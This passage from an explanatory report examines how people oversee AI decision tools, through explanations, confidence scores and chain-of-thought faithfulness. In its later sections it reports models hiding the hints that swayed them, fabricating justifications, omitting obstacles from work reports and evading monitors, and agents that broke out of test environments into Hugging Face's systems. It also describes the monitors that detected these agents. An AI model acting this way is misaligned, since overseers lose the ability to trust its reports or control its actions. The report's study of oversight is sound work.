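The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. To check the route, they would have had to trace every step on the maze themselves. When the AI's route was shown as a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. This supports the third premise, at least for people who can reject an answer freely and lose nothing by it, unlike a Polish employment adviser whose manager prohibited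 overrides.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In another of the studies, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze led to less over-reliance than a bonus of one cent. On this account, overseers who accept wrong outputs may be responding sensibly to an explanation that takes as long to check as the original task takes to do.

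*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. It reviews results from 29 decision tasks. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly described how the AI had reached its output. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

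The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results had been published. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and measured the effect.

Even so, a line through a maze is an unusually good explanation. A real tool may give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains no visible mistake. Many outputs also give an overseer nothing to verify at the time. The explanation for a risk score can list a defendant's previous convictions, but nobody can check today whether he will reoffend next year.

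Some tools can make only one of their answers easy to check. If the CT software reports a bleed, it can highlight the spot for a radiologist to check. If it reports no bleed, there is nothing to highlight, so she would have to read the whole scan to be sure. Highlighting may therefore help her reject false alarms but not find small bleeds that the software missed.

The verification argument implies that links to records would help a benefits caseworker more than a chart of the points assigned to each factor, because the caseworker can check whether a document is missing but not whether its absence should count for 15 points.

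However, making the AI's answer easy to check may not be enough. In the study by Jain and colleagues, fact-checkers did best when they saw quotations without the AI's verdict. If checking takes more than a glance, people may stop looking once they see the AI's answer.

### Making people judge first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that help people understand an AI from those that encourage them to consider the evidence themselves. Designers can encourage this by hiding the AI's answer until the overseer has recorded her own, or by making her wait before she sees an explanation. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions.

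In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether such designs reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions but also fewer of its right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A manager who picks the interface staff prefer could therefore pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

The third apartment experiment, with 1,000 participants, also supports having people make their own judgment first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price before they learned that a model existed, then let them revise their estimates. People who could see the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments did. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms before the model's details distracted them. However, comparing separate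 experiments gives weaker evidence than assigning people to different designs within one experiment.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which doctors became more accurate if they saw suggestions before forming their own hypotheses, but gained little if the suggestions came later. This may be because doctors who have already made up their minds are harder to influence with good advice as well as bad.

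Another way to protect people's judgment is to give them smaller questions without showing them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the AI's two most likely answers, using 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. People who answered smaller questions did not show this imbalance, but where the AI was right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw the two answers.

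Judging first also takes time. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 files a day and needs five minutes to judge each one herself, plus a minute to compare her judgment with the tool's. That takes six hours, compared with one hour if she only looks over the tool's outputs at a minute each. An office that bought the tool to save time will not want to lose those five hours, but it could ask her to judge first in one file out of five, which would bring the total to two hours. It could choose the files where a mistake would do the most harm.

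*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several cognitive forcing functions on people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Even with these designs, participants were generally less accurate on tasks where the researchers had planted errors than on tasks without any.

### From online volunteers to professionals

Many of these experiments used paid online participants, who have little to lose if they are wrong and usually no expertise in the task. Over-reliance is not limited to them, however, as professionals also follow wrong advice.

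*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
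|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment varied whether the advice was right, so it did not test whether explanations would have helped. It does show that experience reduced over-reliance without removing it. Its conditions were also unusual, because users would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases after a perfect start.

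Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans rated as normal fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even when told that the system was unreliable.

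Professionals therefore tend to over-rely on AI as volunteers do, but to a different degree. The studies of clinicians and neurosurgeons also suggest that highlighting an image adds little for professionals, just as explanations added little for the volunteers in Bansal and colleagues' study.

It is less certain that the benefit seen in the maze tasks extends to work like diagnosis, because checking a diagnosis takes medical knowledge, while anyone can see a line cross a wall. A specialist might be able to verify an explanation that a volunteer couldn't understand, in which case the online studies understate how much explanations can help specialists. But the clinicians who saw a biased model's highlighting presumably knew enough to recognise that bone density was irrelevant, and the highlighting still didn't help them.

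Professionals also use a tool for months, while most volunteers take part in a single session. Jain and colleagues found that as their fact-checkers got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards the AI's answer began to make them worse at it. A hospital that tests an explanation on new staff may need to test it again once they know the job.

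## Knowing when the system is unsure

Checking an explanation takes time, so overseers also want to know which cases are worth checking. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, three of the four groups asked for confidence scores, and a member of the fourth wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most".

A confidence score is a tool's estimate of the chance that its output is right. If the CT software gives a scan a 20 per cent probability of bleeding and reports no bleed, its confidence in that report is 80 per cent.

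The EDPS warns against assuming that a tool will hand over the cases it cannot deal with to a person. A tool may calculate that its output is very uncertain and still proceed, unless its developers have built it to stop and alert someone.

### Calibration, ranking and unfamiliar cases

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70 per cent of the decisions it makes with 70 per cent confidence should be right. In the table, three imaginary tools make the same 1,000 benefits decisions and the same 50 errors, but state different levels of confidence.

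| Decisions | Wrong | Share right | Calibrated tool states | Overconfident tool states | Tool with a single score states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 12 | 88% | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| 800 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

The expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of decisions that are right, weighted by the number of decisions at each confidence level. For the overconfident tool, it is (100 × 25 + 100 × 10 + 800 × 0) / 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points. This average is small even though the gap is 25 points for the decisions that most need checking.

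The tool with a single score is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 95 per cent for all 1,000 decisions and 950 of them are right. But its score doesn't help an overseer choose which decisions to review. That requires scores that tend to be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. Researchers measure this with another AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, it is 0.86 for the first two tools and 0.5, no better than chance, for the third.

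Developers can often fix calibration after building a tool, for example by having it display 70 per cent wherever it used to display 95. Ranking is harder to improve because, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) points out, improving it usually requires changing the model or its training.

A warning that a case is unlike the training data alerts the overseer that the system's confidence score may be unreliable for that case, which neither calibration nor ranking can do. Software trained on adults' scans might report 97 per cent confidence for a child's scan, but its good record with adults would be no reason to believe that figure. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, a scene that was rare in its training data. The warning can't replace the score, however, because how unusual a case is doesn't determine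 how hard it is to decide.

### Reviewing 100 decisions out of 1,000

Suppose an overseer has time to review 100 of the 1,000 decisions in the table. If she picks them at random, she will see about 5 of the 50 errors. If she picks the 100 decisions that the calibrated tool was least confident about, she will see 30. She won't see the other 20 because the tool was confident about them.

With the overconfident tool, she would still see 30 errors this way, because it ranks the decisions in the same order. But many offices set a fixed threshold instead. If hers reviews every decision with confidence below 80 per cent, the calibrated tool will send her the right 100 decisions and the overconfident tool will send her none, so all 50 errors will go out.

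Overconfidence does more damage when it affects only some cases, because it then also changes how decisions rank by certainty. For example, half of the 100 least certain decisions might come from handwritten forms and contain 20 of the 30 errors. If the tool wrongly states 99 per cent for all of these forms, they drop out of her review. Fifty decisions from the middle row replace them, with about 6 errors among them, so she sees about 16 errors instead of 30.

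Real tools may also rank errors less well than this one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for language models answering factual questions and finds that the AUC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Assuming the scores of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the overseer's 100 reviews would then include roughly 14 to 26 errors, which is still much better than 5.

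But it is a poor basis for letting a tool handle the confident cases alone. The same paper estimates that a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5 per cent. A person who had to handle everything the model discarded would get about 60 of every 100 cases.

### What people do with the scores

People can encounter an AI's error without correcting it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

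Participants who saw the score switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who did not see it. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. A low score was a good reason to doubt the AI's prediction, but people's own predictions were less accurate than the AI's even where its confidence was lowest. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant is in a stronger position because they can get more information.

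Later experiments have found larger benefits. In a 2025 study, Li and Steyvers showed moving dots in four colours to 110 people and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answers. On their own, they were right about 55 per cent of the time.

| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence ranked its errors (AUC) | People's accuracy after advice |
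|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI in the last row helped people more than three more accurate AIs did, which is another reason not to choose a product by accuracy alone. But an AUC of 0.99 is far above what the review of language models found. At a more realistic 0.76, people did only 2 points better than with uninformative confidence scores.

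People can also learn to correct for a badly calibrated tool. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and were told the answer after each of 50 rounds. Those with an overconfident AI judged 55 per cent of cases correctly in the first ten rounds and 87 per cent in the last ten. Those whose AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high struggled. Their accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent, but 44 per cent of them never really learned the pattern.

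Few overseers have such good conditions for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds and learned of each one immediately. The benefits tool would make two or three errors in 50 decisions, and the caseworker might never hear about them.

Some researchers have tried adjusting the displayed confidence score to suit the way people read it. According to prospect theory, people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers added a correction based on this theory to a calibrated model. It also cites a study in which people did better with an AI that overstated its confidence. Such adjustments may work in an experiment, but an overseer needs to compare the score with the tool's record, and she can't do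 that if the designer has altered the score to influence her.

### Confidence in a language model's wording

Language models usually answer without showing a confidence score, so people have to judge from the wording how far to trust them. Researchers can calculate a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this figure with how confident readers of the model's explanation were that its answer was right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers from one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

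The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did only a little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they rejected a model's answer they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

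These models are old, and newer ones may word their answers differently. But the result is a good reason to give overseers the internal figure, or wording based on it, instead of leaving them to judge an answer by how fluent it sounds.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little to showing people how certain it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. Participants in all three were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high. These ratings are self-reported, so they don't show whether anyone caught more errors.

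### The confident errors

High confidence scores may lead people to stop checking predictions carefully. Zhang and colleagues' participants accepted more of the AI's predictions when they saw high scores. This is sensible if the scores are reliable, because it frees time for cases that are more likely to be wrong. But if the tool becomes overconfident about some new kind of case, its errors will be in cases that people aren't checking carefully.

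Random checks are the best way to learn how often the tool is wrong when it is confident. The overseer could spend 80 of her 100 reviews on the least confident decisions and draw the other 20 at random from the rest. Her reviews would then include about 25 errors, compared with 30 if she reviewed only the least confident decisions.

Random checks take time to reveal a problem. If she gets 1,000 decisions a week, four weeks of random checks will cover 80 decisions and find two or three errors. If a new application form then raises the error rate among these decisions to 10 per cent, the next four weeks will find about eight. Reviewing only the least confident decisions might never reveal the change. During random checks, she should not see the system's confidence score until she has made her own judgment, because a high score may lead her to approve decisions she is supposed to be testing.

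The EDPS likewise recommends checking more of the cases where the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample represents different groups of people. It also points out that sampling has limits. If the office reviews decisions after they take effect, a claimant may lose money before anyone finds the error, and the check doesn't protect claimants whose files are not in the sample.

Rare errors create another problem, because people become less vigilant when nearly everything they check is right. Airport security has a partial remedy called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office could similarly plant files with known errors, as long as no planted decision reached a real claimant. The planted files would test the overseer's attention and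 supplement the random checks, which test the tool.

### A score for each case or an average for each type

Faas and colleagues suggest showing graders the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise. They think this could help people understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses better than showing a score on every test would. It might also keep graders from returning to their habit of marking one answer at a time.

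Suppose 100 of the 1,000 benefits decisions concern self-employed people, and 15 of these are wrong. An overseer who knows the tool is weak here and reviews all 100 will find 15 errors, half as many as she would find with good scores for individual cases. But she may notice that the tool keeps treating a claimant's takings as profit, and once she reports this, the developers can fix it for everyone. She might never see the pattern if she were reviewing a list of doubtful files from all over the office.

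The office should use the results of its random checks to show how often the tool has been right about each type of case, rather than its average certainty. If the tool is overconfident about self-employed people, its average certainty for them may be 97 per cent even though only 85 per cent of its decisions are right. At 20 checks a week, about two will concern self-employed people, so it will take nearly a year to collect 100 of these checks.

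People cannot tell from a system's average accuracy, even when the figure is correct, which individual outputs to accept. In the visual reasoning task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, but they were right only 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing its answers. They were less likely to switch to the AI's conflicting answer when they were surer of their own.

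## When the tool writes out its own reasoning

If the benefits tool is a language model, the caseworker may see a paragraph instead of a list of points. She might read that the claimant moved in March, that the new rent is lower and that the claimant hasn't reported it. She can ask the tool why it discounted the landlord's letter, or have it go through its steps one at a time. The paragraph gives her a reason she could repeat to the claimant or a tribunal, which the points did not. But a language model can write an equally good paragraph even if the rent had nothing to do with the flag.

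### Three texts an overseer might see

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. An overseer might see all of this text, a summary, or a justification that the model writes after answering.

| Text | When it appears | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Before the answer | It may be long, hard to follow and incomplete |
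| Summary | After the reasoning | It may drop the step that mattered |
| Justification | After the answer | It may defend an answer that the model reached in some other way |

The caseworker will probably see only a summary or a justification. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) explain that developers hesitate to release the full reasoning because rivals could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman want developers to share it with qualified outsiders, such as independent evaluators, but not with every customer.

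The reply to a follow-up question is also a justification. If she asks "Did the change of address affect this?" and the tool answers no, that is weak evidence about how it reached its original answer.

### Testing with a hint

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Researchers can't tell this from the text alone, so they plant a cause and look for it in the explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test has four steps:

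1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the model now answers B, which suggests that the hint changed its answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of those cases, the rate is 60 per cent.

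Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that they found cues such as an expert's supposed answer influenced models that never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues tested newer models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate a full account. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when the researchers rewarded models for choosing the hinted wrong answers, the models often made up justifications for those answers.

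Young's rates were higher, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent with an average of 69.7. Models still failed to acknowledge the hint in 3,115 of the 10,276 changed answers. They were worst at acknowledging the kinds of hint that a benefits file might contain. When the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before, they acknowledged it only 35.5 per cent of the time, and they acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time. An earlier refusal or a senior officer's suspicions in a file could sway a tool in much the same way.

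Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. A word search is a crude measure, but the gap is so large that someone who sees only the answer will probably miss most such influences.

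How often models acknowledge using hints depends heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. When Young's study judged the same responses a second way, its average rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

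Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. If the professor's opinion leads a model to redo one step of its working, and the new step appears in the text, the text may describe the working accurately without mentioning the professor. According to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, at least for some models. The objection is good, though the models were small or medium-sized. A caseworker would still want to know that a colleague's remark had led the tool to reconsider.

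A language model may also change its answer by chance when it is asked the same question again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests neglect this. Young reduced the problem by using settings that make responses as repeatable as possible and counting only switches to the hinted answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so an office that adds written reasons to a tool should measure the tool's accuracy again.

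### Predicting the next case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If the observer gets 80 out of 100 predictions right without explanations and 84 with them, the explanations have removed 4 of the observer's 20 mistakes, or 20 per cent.

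Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' prediction mistakes. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about how the model decides. However, the observers were five other language models, so the study doesn't show that the explanations would help a caseworker predict better.

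Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Finding this inconsistency took a second run with one detail changed, because the first explanation was reasonable on its own. A benefits office could run the same test on a sample of files, changing the claimant's sex or neighbourhood to see whether the decision and the stated reason stay the same.

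### What developers disclose

Developers publish a report called a system card with a new model. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's scores still show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not regularly report on faithfulness in its safety reports, but it rates how easily a person can follow the reasoning. It describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

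OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that the model conceals its reasons in ordinary office work. Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 model does not always write out its reasoning about being graded.

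OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Training may partly counter this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output, and the reasoning then helped other systems predict unsafe responses.

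Developers run these tests to detect dangerous behaviour by the model, not mistakes about a claimant's rent. But even developers, who can read the full reasoning, don't treat it as a complete account. A benefits office that sees only a summary has even less reason to treat what it sees as complete.

### Doctors who read a model's reasons

Seeing the tool's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

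A language model can also show its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, but no written argument. The doctor judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer.

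Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones. The table shows what happened when the doctor and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | A passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
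| Model wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When doctors thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they usually gave up a right one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that these passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question. A lawyer could make the same mistake with a real judgment that concerns the right area of law but doesn't decide the point.

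The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive, and a doctor who already doubted the model may have judged its sources more harshly. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. The finding is a strong reason to test cited sources more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the sources caused the harm.

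Other trials have tested access to a language model more generally. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2025 trial on managing patients' care found that doctors scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Doctors and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial.

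*From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found possible benefits for some tasks and a great deal of uncertainty. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases. Doctors may behave differently with a patient in the room. In one trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from the notes of doctors who hadn't, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the reports. The comparison doesn't show what doctors would do with an incorrect report.

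### Whether unfaithful reasons are still useful

Suppose the benefits tool flags a file because a previous officer called the claimant "suspicious", but its written explanation says the rent fell and cites the tenancy agreement. The explanation is unfaithful, but if the agreement confirms the lower rent, the caseworker still has good grounds to write to the claimant. People who defend written reasons can therefore apply the verification argument to prose and argue that the caseworker needs a claim she can check, not an accurate account of how the tool produced the flag.

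The opposing view is that fluent reasons make people less likely to check. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some trainees named persuasive, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. Three recalled a case where they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes over-reliance worse, but notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly. The dermatology trial offers indirect evidence of this, because the doctors could see the sources and had to judge each one, but still abandoned right answers.

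A caseworker who checks a paragraph can find false statements but, as with the list of points, not missing facts. Unfaithful reasons are therefore most useful when she already knows the file and can look up each claim quickly. In an office with a large backlog, she doesn't have time to learn the file or check the claims.

Faithfulness matters more to anyone who has to judge the tool as a whole. If the tool singles out people from one neighbourhood and finds a different true reason to investigate each of them, every explanation will pass the caseworker's check. A manager who collects the stated reasons will see rent, missing documents and late replies, but not the neighbourhood. To detect the pattern, she would have to compare which files the tool flags, or rerun some of them with a different address.

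### Reviewing an agent's record

The overseer of an AI agent has to review a long record of steps instead of one recommendation. Suppose an agent works through 400 benefits files overnight and takes 30 steps on each. The record will have 12,000 entries, and reading them at five seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. If 240 of the entries change a payment or send a letter, the overseer could spend a minute on each of those and finish in four hours. To do this, she needs a record that separates steps that change something from steps that only read or calculate. She also needs a list of what the agent is allowed to do, so she can tell when it has exceeded its permissions.

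The agent's report of its work can't replace an automatic log of every action. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent might fail to open the landlord's letter, use last year's rent and report the rent as checked. The log would show the failed attempt, so the overseer should compare the report with the log, at least for files where a payment changed.

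The log may include the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but the reasoning doesn't always help. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19 per cent of them when it was given only the actions, and 51 per cent when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed how many records the simulation covered or explained the result, and a person might respond differently. In other tests, the reasoning helped checkers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Until there is better evidence, an overseer would do well to form her own view of the actions before she reads the reasoning.

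If an agent can do damage within minutes, the person overseeing it can't wait until morning to read the log. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors its own agents. AI reviewers examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and other agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. In September, when a model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

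OpenAI also replayed the records of a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. These are the company's own results, and a known incident is easier to catch than a new one.

The person who receives such an alert needs to know which step triggered it, what the agent did before and after, and what it can still do while she reads. She also needs the authority to stop it without first proving that something is wrong. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish the share of harmful behaviour that their monitoring misses in tests. Without that figure, she can't judge how likely it is that the agent did something harmful on a night without alerts.

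## What happened in hospitals and public offices that use these tools

Hospitals and public offices rarely know which of a tool's outputs are wrong, whereas researchers running an experiment know because they planted the errors. Studies of tools in everyday use therefore have to judge oversight by other evidence, such as how often staff disagree with the tool and what happens to people afterwards. The advantage of these studies is that they cover real decisions about children and patients, often made by staff who have used the tool for years.

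### The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can call a hotline if they think someone is abusing or neglecting a child. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since 2016, both have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years, and staff use the score alongside other information.

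The screener, however, has to decide whether the current allegation justifies an investigation. A family with a long history may get a high score even if the caller's complaint is trivial.

The county published technical documents about the tool but told its own staff little, because it feared they would manipulate the data to get the scores they wanted. The screen showed a number or a message that an investigation was mandatory, with no reasons. Nine call screeners and four supervisors told researchers how they tried to understand the scores. They bet on the score before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person affected the score. Withholding information had encouraged some of the tinkering the county wanted to prevent.

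Some of the workers' theories were right, such as the belief that repeated reports raise the score. Many also thought that the score rose with the number of people on a report, which was only partly right. More parents or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it. Suppose a screener sees a score of 18 for a mother of five and discounts it because she thinks the number of children raised it. The children actually lowered the score, so something else must have raised it, and the screener has no reason to look for that other cause.

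Workers had better grounds for disagreeing when they had information the tool lacked. In one case, the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the family. Workers also recognised parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other, which raised the score without showing that the child was in danger.

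These are the workers' own accounts, and they don't show how often the workers were right to disagree. Several workers said they could use the score better if they knew what went into it.

### When the Allegheny scores were wrong

A software fault let researchers check what workers did with incorrect scores. After the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool might score a family with a history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those that workers had seen up to December 2017.

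If the tool scored a child's risk of removal at 18 or more, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and only a supervisor could override the label. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Investigating a mislabelled case was not necessarily an error, because the allegation itself may have justified a visit.

Workers did better when the fault made the score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since over half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

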